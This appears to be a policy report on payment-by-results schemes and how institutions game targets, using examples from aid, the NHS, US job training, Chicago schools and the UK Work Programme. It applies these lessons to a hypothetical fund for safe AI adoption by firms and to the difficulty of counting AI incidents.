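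The phone credit rewarded good records rather than high vaccination counts, so the study did not test Gavi's kind of payment. The researchers also had no figures for similar clinics without the training and the reward. Still, some staff inflated their numbers even though nobody was paying them per injection and they knew that researchers were checking.

Official numbers can also be too low. According to WHO and UNICEF (2026), Sierra Leone's official coverage with the tuberculosis vaccine was 74 percent in 2021 and 73 percent in 2022, while surveys found 98 and 97 percent. A country paid on the official numbers would have lost a lot of money because of poor paperwork.

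### Rwanda and the students who were coming anyway

Rwanda's agreement with DFID, signed in 2012, is closer to what Birdsall and Savedoff had in mind. DFID offered up to £9 million over three years and let the government choose its methods and spend the money as it liked. It paid for each pupil above the 2011 level who sat the final exam of primary, lower secondary or upper secondary school. The rate was £50 or £100 the first time numbers improved and £10 after that. At Rwanda's insistence, DFID also paid £50 for each additional teacher with good enough English to teach in it.

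Clist, Whitty and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Results-Based Aid in Rwandan Education*, compared the exam numbers with predictions based on each district's past trends and resources, and interviewed officials and head teachers. DFID had paid £5.44 million by the end.

| Result | Before | 2014 | Paid | What the evaluators concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils sitting the primary exam | 154,954 | 157,123 | £0.78m | Would have happened anyway |
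| Pupils sitting the lower secondary exam | 77,420 | 86,091 | £1.93m | Cause unclear, partly the size of the year group |
| Students sitting the upper secondary exam | 46,558 | 69,283 | £1.55m | Would have happened anyway |
| Teachers with good enough English | 3.2% | 49% | £1.18m | The two tests were not comparable |

*(The English baseline is from 2012, the others from 2011.)*

The 49 percent jump in upper secondary seems to come from a large intake of students in 2009, before anyone signed the agreement. Rwanda made the first nine years of schooling free that year, and an unusually large group of children started secondary school. They moved up from class to class at ordinary rates and sat the final exam five years later.

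DFID's formula made the problem worse because it calculated payments separately for each province and for boys and girls, and ignored any falls. If one province gains 1,000 exam-sitters and another loses 1,000, a donor paying £50 for each additional pupil under these rules owes £50,000, although the national total has not changed. In 2014, 5,971 fewer pupils sat the primary exam than the year before, but DFID still paid £122,610 for primary results. Using 2011 as the baseline also helped Rwanda, because it was a poor year for primary. A 2010 baseline would have cut the first primary payment by 40 percent.

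The teachers took a different English test in 2014 than in 2012, under different conditions, and the British Council, which ran the surveys, expected every change to raise the scores. DFID paid £50 for each of the 23,562 teachers counted as newly competent. Some of them probably had improved, but nobody can say how many.

Going by the evaluators' conclusions, about 43 percent of the money paid for results that would have happened anyway. Another 22 percent paid for an improvement in English that nobody could confirm. Just over a third went to lower secondary, where numbers were above trend in 2013. The evaluators attributed this to several causes, including an official instruction that students who had skipped the exam must go back and sit it. They found no sign that the aid agreement had prompted the instruction, but said it would have been gaming if it had.

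The evaluators had only a few years of data and no comparison group, because the agreement covered the whole country, so they could not have detected a small effect. They heard that the agreement helped senior officials hold the government to its education priorities. But the government already wanted more children in school, and many officials who might have made changes did not know how the payments worked.

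In Ethiopia, DFID's twin scheme paid for each additional student who passed an exam. The exam was graded on a curve, so the pass rate should have stayed the same however much students learned. It rose anyway because the exam agency changed its statistical method, and DFID paid for the increase.

### What reviewers made of the first decade

Clist reviewed these two agreements along with six other projects that DFID had funded wholly or in part, worth about £1.7 billion in total. Clist found no evidence that payment by results led to fundamentally more innovation or autonomy, and a range of success and failure much like that of other aid. (Clist had also led the statistical work in Rwanda, so the review is not an independent check on that evaluation.)

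Some projects did well. In northern Uganda, clinics paid by results earned 50 percent of the available performance points, compared with 20 percent for conventionally funded clinics in a nearby region, though the two regions may have differed in other ways. A training scheme in Nepal raised employment outside farming by 15 to 16 percentage points, but the researchers compared the whole scheme with no scheme, so the payment method may explain little of the gain. In Pakistan, an independent evaluation found that on most indicators the project areas had improved only as much as comparison areas, or less, although DFID's own data and a mid-term review had been favorable.

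Clist found few clear cases of gaming beyond the vaccination figures. In Zimbabwe, where donors rewarded clinics for certain services, the researchers saw no fall in unrewarded services, which is evidence against the worry that clinics would shift effort away from them. A more common problem than gaming was a measure that didn't capture the goal, as with exam-sitting in Rwanda. This fits the earlier suspicion that honest distortions matter more than fraud. However, the sample could have missed some fraud because Clist could only include projects that had evaluations. DFID had ended a malaria program in Tanzania after suspecting fraud, and the program left no robust evidence to review.

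Wider reviews report more favourable results. Duvendack (2017), in *Semi-systematic review to understand Payments-by-Results mechanisms in developing countries*, collected 100 quantitative studies, most of which found a significant positive effect on the result that the funder was paying for. These effects could reflect real improvement, gaming or both, since each raises the measure that earns the money. In the 71 health studies, 60 percent of the measures were outputs, such as the number of procedures.

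In *Payment by Results in Aid*, a review of 48 sources for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA), Dijkstra (2023) judged the evidence on effectiveness to be mixed, and weaker in the better studies. Few of the studies verified the data independently or looked for manipulation. One of the sources, a statistical review by Ogundeji and colleagues, found that studies with weaker designs were 24 times more likely than randomised trials to report a positive effect. Duvendack found no such pattern, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

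Dijkstra also describes a scheme in Ghana that gave districts more money if they met good-management conditions, such as publishing accounts and holding meetings. Districts' average score on these conditions rose from 45 to 82 percent between 2008 and 2013. Sabbi and Stroh later compared the scores with a separate league table of services such as water, schools and clinics, and found a correlation of only 0.11 across 216 districts. In one district, officials had written minutes for a meeting that never took place. The score was evidently a poor guide to services, but the weak correlation doesn't prove that the scheme failed, because better management might take years to improve a water supply.

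### Would the money alone have done as much?

Most schemes that pay for results give a clinic or ministry extra money as well as an incentive, so comparing a scheme with no scheme doesn't separate the effects of the two. Dijkstra describes a review of 59 studies of performance pay in health, by Diaconu and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Performance pay may have improved health slightly compared with ordinary care, but it made little or no difference to health outcomes compared with other ways of helping clinics. Most of this evidence was of low certainty.

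Singh and colleagues, in another review that Dijkstra covers, offer a likely reason. Many of the gains seem to have come from better supplies of medicines and equipment, which ordinary funding can also buy. In a 2022 World Bank report on financial incentives in health, Damien de Walque, Eeshani Kandpal and colleagues similarly concluded that clinics with unconditional funding generally did about as well as clinics with performance pay.

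The best counterexample is El Salvador, where a regional health initiative promised governments a bonus worth 25 percent of the project's funding if they reached agreed targets for mothers and children in poor areas, and had outsiders check the results. Preventive care rose by 42 percent in municipalities under this scheme and by 20 percent under conventional aid, both relative to municipalities with national funding only. The increase came from the authorities hiring more staff and opening more facilities, apparently because the bonus had caught their attention, rather than from health workers becoming more productive. The authorities did not choose the municipalities at random, but the difference is large.

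### Did the idea fail, or did nobody try it?

Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency, argued in *The Clash of the Counter-Bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that the aid programs that are easiest to measure tend to be the least transformative. Donors who need countable results will choose vaccinations over slowly building a competent health ministry. Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* argued that aid works better when field staff can use their judgment, especially where conditions are unpredictable and results are hard to verify. An early version of that work, from 2014, found that World Bank projects with payment by results had no more autonomy than others, which undercuts one of the main arguments for paying by results.

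Defenders of payment by results reasonably answer that donors never really tried it. Clist agrees that none of the eight projects was "big" payment by results, Clist's term for schemes with large rewards, an excellent outcome measure, a long contract and real freedom for the recipient. Clist found more examples of the "small" kind, with modest rewards on a simple measure that is cheap to check, and some of these worked by drawing attention to a bottleneck. Clist considers schemes that fall between the two the worst. DFID's schemes often combined the new payments with its old procedures, and charities in its girls' education program took fewer risks because they feared losing 10 percent of their money.

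Clist nevertheless calls it naive to blame donors for not following the ideal, because they face the same political pressures in every kind of aid. Donors find it hard to withhold money. Dijkstra cites a survey in which 60 percent of 46 education staff at five aid agencies said they tended to change an indicator when the recipient missed it. If the donor won't enforce an incentive, it mostly just adds reporting work.

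The two sides also disagree about the cost of verification. Defenders expected it to be modest, and Fan and McQueston thought recent World Bank experience supported this view. But in Afghanistan, verification accounted for 23 percent of the cost of a health scheme that was not cost-effective. A scheme in Colombia compared well with a traditional loan, and it could rely on selective audits because the government's data were already good. So verification seems to be cheap mainly where data are already good and it is least needed. Clist found no evidence that verification had improved recipients' ordinary statistics.

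The evidence so far favours the sceptics on aid to governments. El Salvador's experience suggests that paying for outcomes sometimes works, but donors planning such a scheme should assume that they will end up with the compromised version.

### From governments to firms

Dijkstra thinks payment by results suits commercial suppliers better than states, especially in sectors such as water and energy, where results are tangible and follow quickly from the work. A company may have no reason to connect a poor household unless it is paid to. In one World Bank comparison, 85 percent of 37 projects of this kind met their objectives, against about 57 percent of 13 conventional ones, although the Bank graded its own projects, each against its own targets.

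Safe use of AI is less tangible than a water connection, and even a count of connections can mislead. Sweden paid companies in Zambia for each household they connected to off-grid electricity, and by September 2019 they had connected 145,000 customers. In a survey of 626 customers, 83 percent said their lives had very much improved. But 36 percent had had trouble using the product, and 63 percent of the problems were still unresolved, so perhaps one in four or five customers still had a problem with their connection.

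Some of the difficulties in aid come from dealing with states and would matter less in a grant program. DFID paid Rwanda's central government, but schools and teachers had to do the work, whereas a small firm that receives a grant can change its own practice. A few million pounds is trivial to a national government, but £10,000 matters to a small firm, so the firm is more likely to respond to the incentive and also more likely to game it. An agency can refuse to pay one firm in a thousand without damaging diplomatic relations, but it may still hesitate to fail 400 of them because the minister would have to explain why.

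Rwanda's problem with deadweight applies almost unchanged to AI adoption, because firms are already taking up AI and learning to manage it without help. Suppose the invented fund pays £1,000 for each firm, above a baseline of 300, that tests its AI tools for errors. By the end of the year, 400 firms would have been testing without the payment. With it, 500 test, but 700 say they do. If the fund pays on the reported figure, it spends £400,000 on 400 additional firms but changes the behaviour of only 100, at £4,000 each.

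| Firms that report testing | Number | Would verification stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Tested before the scheme began | 300 | No payment to stop |
| Would have started anyway | 100 | No |
| Started because of the payment | 100 | No |
| Don't test | 200 | Yes |

An honest inspector would save the fund £200,000 of the £300,000 it wastes. The other £100,000 goes to firms that really do test their tools, so no inspector could find fault with them.

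The Gavi case also applies to AI programs, but misreporting would be harder to detect. Governments could get more money from Gavi by overstating how many children they had vaccinated, but existing household surveys could expose the inflated counts. A firm can look safe simply by leaving incidents out of its reports, and no comparable survey covers the people its AI has harmed.

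## How have public services gamed their targets, and did the targets still do good?

Household surveys exposed Gavi's inflated vaccination counts, but a government that pays firms to adopt AI will seldom have such a good second source. People who adjust figures to meet a target often leave a pattern in the data, though, and auditors and economists have found such patterns in English emergency care, American job training, Chicago's schools and a British employment program. Some of their methods need only the records an agency already holds.

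### Ambulances that arrived in just under eight minutes

From 2001, the English health department published a yearly rating, from zero to three stars, for each local organisation (or "trust") in the National Health Service (NHS). The rating combined about 50 targets, a few of which counted most, and managers of failing trusts could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this a system of "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

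One key target required ambulance crews to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. It was set in 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40 percent. The target began to count towards trusts' star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70 percent.

Inspectors then looked at the recorded response times. The number of calls normally declines unevenly but gradually with each additional minute. In some trusts, it instead jumped at eight minutes and collapsed immediately afterwards. The inspectors found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" their times, apparently by recording calls that took between eight and nine minutes as under eight.

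Economists call this kind of pile-up bunching. To measure it, an analyst fits a smooth curve to the figures well away from the limit, extends the curve across the limit, and compares it with the records. Suppose a trust's other response times suggest about 80 calls between seven and eight minutes and 70 between eight and nine. If its records show 130 and 20, about 50 calls have moved across the limit. The test is easy to run, but it doesn't show how the calls moved, because crews that hurried to arrive within eight minutes would also produce a pile-up.

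Looking for bunching also misses any gaming that leaves the recorded times accurate. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people within the target time, so rural patients would have waited longer.

Similarly, if an AI adoption grant required firms to fix reported errors within five working days, their repair logs might have dozens of entries on day five and hardly any on day six.

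### Four hours in the emergency department

Another target gave hospitals four hours to admit, discharge or transfer each emergency patient. The share who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Waiting times also bunched at four hours, though less sharply than the ambulance times.

Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident they could see them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find an emergency patient a bed, and staff met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

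Patient surveys provided a check that hospitals did not control. In 2004–05 the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96 percent, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had been. Some of this gap may come from patients who misremembered their wait or counted time in the ambulance. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, though by less than the official figures suggest.

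Hospitals also had targets for planned treatment. Government auditors reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In five of those trusts, the changes became known only after pressure from outsiders. Later spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients are known to have lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. The harm was found through the forms on which staff recorded clinical incidents, and could not have been found from the waiting times for new patients.

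Nobody systematically audited the star-rating data, although much of it came from the trusts being rated. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suspect that a government with good results to announce has little desire to fix it.

### Job training and the choice of a date

From the 1980s, the US Job Training Partnership Act funded local agencies to train poor and unemployed people, and rewarded agencies partly for how many trainees had jobs when they left the program. Agencies had some choice over when a trainee formally left. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that agencies used this kind of discretion to maximise their awards.

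Suppose 100 people finish their training just before the reporting year ends, 60 of them have jobs, and the agency needs a rate of 70 percent. If it reports everyone, it fails. If it keeps 15 of the jobless trainees on its books until next year, it passes by reporting 60 real jobs among 85 trainees, or 71 percent, although no additional person has found work.

Courty and Marschke tested whether this behaviour was only an accounting matter and found that it harmed the program's real goal.

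An auditor can look for this kind of gaming by comparing the dates of each person's last training session and formal exit, separately for people with and without jobs. A longer delay for jobless trainees isn't proof, because a good agency might keep helping them look for work. It is stronger evidence if many of them formally exit on the same day, soon after a new reporting year begins.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke infer gaming when the correlation between a measure and the true goal falls after rewards begin, as in the test that Clist cites. A fund could check its safety scores this way, but only if inspectors had visited a sample of firms before funding began. The correlation can also fall without gaming. If the reward brings nearly all firms up to the same score, the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

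Similarly, a grant adviser who must report how many "completed" firms have a working safety process could list struggling firms as still in progress.

### Chicago's answer sheets

In 1996 Chicago's school system began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Around the same time it stopped moving weak pupils up to the next grade automatically. Both changes made test scores matter much more to schools.

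Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), studied every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the city's standard test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for two signs of cheating by teachers or other staff. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next, because pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways:

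- a block of identical answers to consecutive questions that pupils of that ability were very unlikely to give by chance
- an unusually high similarity between pupils' answers across the whole test
- very high similarity on a few questions and ordinary similarity on the rest
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Jacob and Levitt looked for classes that had both an unusual jump in scores and suspiciously similar answers. Either sign can appear without cheating, since a talented teacher can raise scores sharply and a class that has spent months on fractions may answer fraction questions alike. In most classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated, but unusual jumps were much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year.

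They also tested their method by altering answer sheets themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, they caught the cheating only 4 percent of the time. With six answers for half of a class, they caught it in a little over half of cases. When they simulated a good teacher who produced the same gain without cheating, they wrongly flagged the class about 2 percent of the time.

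In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions of cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of the test a few weeks after the first. Because the retest didn't count towards anything, pupils might have tried less hard, so the researchers also retested classes they did not suspect. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. These are the average gains since spring 2001.

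| Classrooms | Gain on the first test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Big gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without big gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Big gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

*(The random group combines reading and maths. The others are for reading.)*

The good teachers' classes kept their gains, while the suspected cheaters' classes lost their excess gains. The pattern was the same but weaker in maths. The school system investigated 29 classrooms, and six teachers lost their jobs, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.

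Cheating also increased with the stakes, as Campbell would have expected. After the 1996 changes, it roughly doubled in classes with weak pupils but did not change significantly in classes with average or strong pupils. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' test were about 50 percent more likely to cheat than teachers who did not.

In a grant program, the equivalent would be a bakery, a lettings agent and a dental clinic that use the same consultant and give the same answers to the hardest questions in their risk assessments.

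### The Work Programme's easy and hard cases

The UK's Work Programme, which started in 2011, paid contractors mostly by results to get long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. The government referred people to the contractors in each area at random, so no contractor could pick only promising clients.

Contractors could still choose whom to help properly. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, define "creaming" as prioritizing people who are likely to find work, and "parking" as deliberately neglecting those who are not. One provider told researchers that staff sorted clients into green, amber and red. Green clients came in once or twice a week, while red ones might get a phone call once a month.

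Ministers had expected this, and set different payments for nine groups of clients. But they defined the groups by the type of benefit each person received, which is a crude guide to how hard it is to find that person a job. A contractor would earn the same fee for an experienced bookkeeper as for someone who struggles to read, if both were on the same benefit. Carter and Whitworth argue that such broad groups may have encouraged creaming by paying the same for easy and hard cases.

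Contractors' spending plans were further evidence that they neglected harder-to-help people. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) found that contractors planned to spend 54 percent less on each person in these groups than they had promised in their bids. Only 11 percent of people on the main benefit for those with health conditions got a lasting job, against an original expectation of 22 percent. That shortfall is weaker evidence of neglect, because the original expectation was too high and the government had begun to refer people who were less ready for work.

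Auditors also found that the program's bonus for high performers would go to every contract, including the worst. This could happen without any gaming because the formula was highly sensitive to the number of people referred. Suppose a contractor finds jobs for 30 percent of each year's clients, always in the year after they join. If referrals fall from 10,000 to 6,000, the 3,000 jobs found for the first year's clients are divided by the second year's 6,000 referrals, giving a rate of 50 percent. The government expected to pay £31 million in bonuses in 2014–15, but would have paid £6 million under an accurate measure.

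The equivalent in a safe-adoption program would be an adviser who is paid for each firm that passes a safety check, and so visits the nearly ready firms every week but phones the lender with a risky credit-scoring tool only once a month.

### Did the targets help anyway?

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement in English health care was genuine. Later researchers have answered part of that question, and their findings are more favourable than the stories of trolleys in hallways suggest.

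Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching of departures just before the four-hour target to estimate its effect on patients. They assumed that the target did not affect patients who left the emergency department within three hours or stayed well beyond four. They used these patients to estimate how long the others would have stayed, and how many of them would have died, without the target.

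The four-hour target shortened stays by an estimated 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected, and by an estimated 59 minutes for those it moved from over four hours to under four. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent. The reduction after a year was about 3 percent.

Hospitals also gamed the target. Doctors admitted about 4.6 percentage points more of their patients to wards, and the extra patients received no significant additional treatment, so many of the admissions were apparently made only to end the measured wait. The extra admissions raised the cost of patients' care over the following 30 days by about 5 percent. Even so, the target cost about $43,000 for each year of life it saved, on the cautious assumption that the benefit lasted only one year.

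Two comparisons by the researchers suggest that quicker care, rather than the additional admissions, saved lives. Patients with the most serious diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. On days when the wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer additional patients, but deaths fell by about as much as on other days.

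This is good evidence, partly because the researchers linked hospital records to official death statistics, which hospital managers could not easily adjust. Its main weakness is that every emergency department in England had the target, leaving none for comparison, so the estimate assumes that staff did not pick healthier patients to hurry through. The hurried patients were about the same age as the others and had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low, if anything. But it can't include people who suffered at home because their ambulance was queuing outside a hospital.

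A later study of more than five million patients in England, reported in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, supports the same conclusion. It found one additional death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. Patients who wait that long may differ from others in ways that the records don't capture, so the figure is weaker evidence that the waits caused the deaths.

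England's targets for planned treatment can be compared with Scotland's, which were milder. England's maximum wait fell in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005, and its managers risked losing their jobs over the targets, a penalty Scotland did not use. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the English regime cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals treated more patients with no apparent fall in emergency care, and the quality of care rose on some measures. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that long waits fell relative to Scotland's in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the improvement differed between the two.

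Propper and colleagues found that hospitals took some patients off their waiting lists, temporarily or permanently, so that their waits no longer counted. They concluded from their measures of quality that this did not harm patients. That is plausible on average, but 25 people losing their sight would barely change a national average.

The Work Programme seems to have helped too. According to *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020*, by DWP, the department that ran the program, participants spent 46 more days in work and 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits over two years than a comparison group. Society gained about £1.75 for each pound spent, with a plausible range from £1.16 to £2.31. But the evaluation covered only people aged 25 and over who had spent a year on benefits for jobseekers. Most people with serious health conditions received other benefits, so these results don't show whether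 the program helped the clients whom contractors had most reason to neglect.

People with health conditions may well have lost out because of this neglect. DWP's *Work Choice impact evaluation* followed participants in a separate program for disabled people and found that their employment rate eight years after referral was 10.9 percentage points higher than a comparison group's. Some of that difference could be due to who joined rather than to the program itself.

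In Chicago and elsewhere, researchers found that much of the gain in official test scores under high stakes did not appear on other tests of the same skills. More generally, Koning and Heinrich (2013) write that performance contracts seem to raise measured results but often bring distortions, and that some governments have gone back to fixed payments.

### How a gamed target can still help

Hospitals gamed the four-hour target, but it still worked because a shorter wait is good for most patients and the easiest way to record a shorter wait was often to provide one. A target is more likely to do harm when faking the number is easier than doing the work, or when the target displaces more important work.

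Suppose the invented fund tells its firms to fix AI errors within five working days of a complaint. Customers report 1,000 errors a year. Without the target, firms fix 600 of them in time and the other 400 on day 15. With it, the firms' logs show 900 repairs in time, but inspectors phone the customers and find that the true number is 800. So 100 of the 300 additional repairs are false, and a newspaper could fairly report that firms had cheated. But firms also fix 200 errors ten days sooner than they would without the target, so customers spend 2,000 fewer days living with a mistake.

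Suppose that firms found the time for these repairs by testing their tools less, and that 60 additional errors went unnoticed for 50 days each. Those 3,000 extra days would make the target harmful overall. The repair logs would show 900 whether or not this had happened, so to find out, the fund would have to pay an outsider to test a sample of tools for errors that no customer had reported, and compare the results with those of similar firms that had no target.

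## Can AI harm be counted directly?

An outsider who tests the tools of the firms in the example fund can find errors that no customer has reported, but an error doesn't necessarily harm anyone. A hiring tool that misreads a CV may deprive someone of a job, or it may reject a person the manager would have rejected anyway. Ideally, a government that wants to know whether its money made AI safer would count the people who were harmed.

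### What there is to count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried to standardise the terms for AI harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm, and hazards include *near misses*. A *serious* incident involves a death or harm of similar gravity.

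These definitions are useful for sorting events, but the number of incidents is a poor measure of harm because each incident counts the same, whatever its scale. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, has one entry for an automated system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 people from the chat service Discord by mistake, and another for scammers who tried to cheat a Florida couple with a fake picture of their missing puppy.

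It also matters who is in a position to notice an event. Here are four that could happen at small firms.

| Event | Example | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A clinic's chatbot puts one patient's results in a letter to another, and a clerk deletes the letter | The clerk |
| Harm the victim notices | A lender's tool confuses two customers and refuses one of them a loan | The customer, and the lender if the customer complains |
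| Harm only the firm notices | An employee pastes customers' medical details into a public chatbot | The employee, perhaps a manager |
| Harm nobody notices | A hiring tool marks down people who took time off work for illness | Nobody, until someone tests the tool on many applications |

Near misses are probably much more common than harms, so a fund could learn from them sooner. But an employee who notices one has little reason to report it and may get into trouble for doing so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses near misses, voluntary reporting and whether a regulator or another agency should run the system. In American aviation, NASA collects pilots' reports on behalf of the regulator, and a pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid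 a penalty.

### Counting from the news

The two best-known trackers depend largely on journalists. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which covers "harms or near harms", and its editors also search for cases. Its incident numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

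That increase is hard to interpret because the count depends on what the editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search local news there and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

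Entries can also arrive years late. One of the 148 concerns a woman whom Maryland police arrested in June 2021 after a facial recognition match. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that late entries keep changing the figures for past years. The most recent year therefore tends to look better at first than it does later, and an official who compares it with older years could mistake the reporting delay for an improvement.

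The OECD's monitor is more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on the events that mention AI. Language models then sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. By 5 December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of the year, while the AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Both trackers cover the same world, so this more than tenfold gap is good evidence that the count depends heavily on the method. Double counting may explain some of the gap, since the OECD's software tends to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a new event.

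Changes in press attention can also move the count. The OECD says that incidents have risen in number but fallen as a share of all AI news. That could mean that AI is getting safer relative to its use, or that newspapers now print more stories about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an effort to classify the AI Incident Database's reports more consistently with language models. This should make kinds of incident easier to compare, but it can't add incidents that nobody reported. Atherton told TIME that all the reporting in the world is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed.

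The bigger problem for a grant program is that small firms seldom make the news. Only five of the 148 entries concern employment, pricing and similar economic harms, the category that would include a biased hiring tool. If newspapers covered one in a hundred of the example fund's 40 incidents a year, one would reach a tracker about once every two and a half years. If the harm rate halved, one would reach a tracker about once every five years.

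### Counting from legal reports

The European Union's AI Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the provider 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

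That website still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the duty has no practical effect yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the sections that determine which systems are high-risk, though it does not explicitly postpone Article 73. Until those sections apply, providers have nothing to report. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore dates the duty from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, has the same two dates for the high-risk rules.

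The figures will still have gaps. A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that a small firm buys in 2026 could therefore stay outside the count as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change its design. The firm using the tool is usually not the provider, so a report depends on the victim telling the firm and the firm telling the vendor. A wrongly refused loan may also not be serious enough for the law to require a report.

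The reports will also go to different authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will receive them directly from some providers, such as those whose system runs on a general-purpose model they built themselves. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so an EU-wide total should eventually exist, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it by grant program.

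Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report incidents. Even so, the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to a news report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

American state laws apply to the same few companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The reports cover events such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. They could give early warning of a catastrophe, but they would not include a dental clinic that leaks its patients' records through an AI tool.

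### Complaints and insurance claims

Someone who thinks a firm has mistreated them can complain to the firm, an ombudsman or a data-protection authority. Complaints can reveal harms too small to attract newspapers or regulators, but they come mostly from people who know that something went wrong and where to complain, and who have the time. A job applicant rejected by software usually never learns that software made the decision. Complaint numbers also depend on how easy it is to complain, so a firm that adds a clear form to its website can look worse than one that hides its phone number.

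An insurance claim is better evidence because somebody has asked for money and an insurer has normally investigated the loss. Claims records are also useful for checking whether firms with a safety certificate lose less. But firms often pay small losses themselves to keep their premiums down, large claims can take years to settle, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Claims also miss some harms to individuals, since missing out on a job interview because of an AI system will rarely lead to a claim.

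### Why fewer reports can be bad news

The number of incidents reported to a government is the number that happened multiplied by the *reporting rate*, the share that gets reported. Suppose the 1,000 firms in the example fund cause 40 incidents a year and report 20 percent of them, or 8. If the fund's advice halves the incidents to 20 but also persuades firms to report 60 percent, the number of reports rises to 12. A rival fund that makes its firms no safer but pays them a bonus for reporting few incidents could see its number of reports fall.

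| Situation | Incidents | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either fund | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| The fund that gives good advice | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| The fund that pays for low counts | 40 | 10% | 4 |

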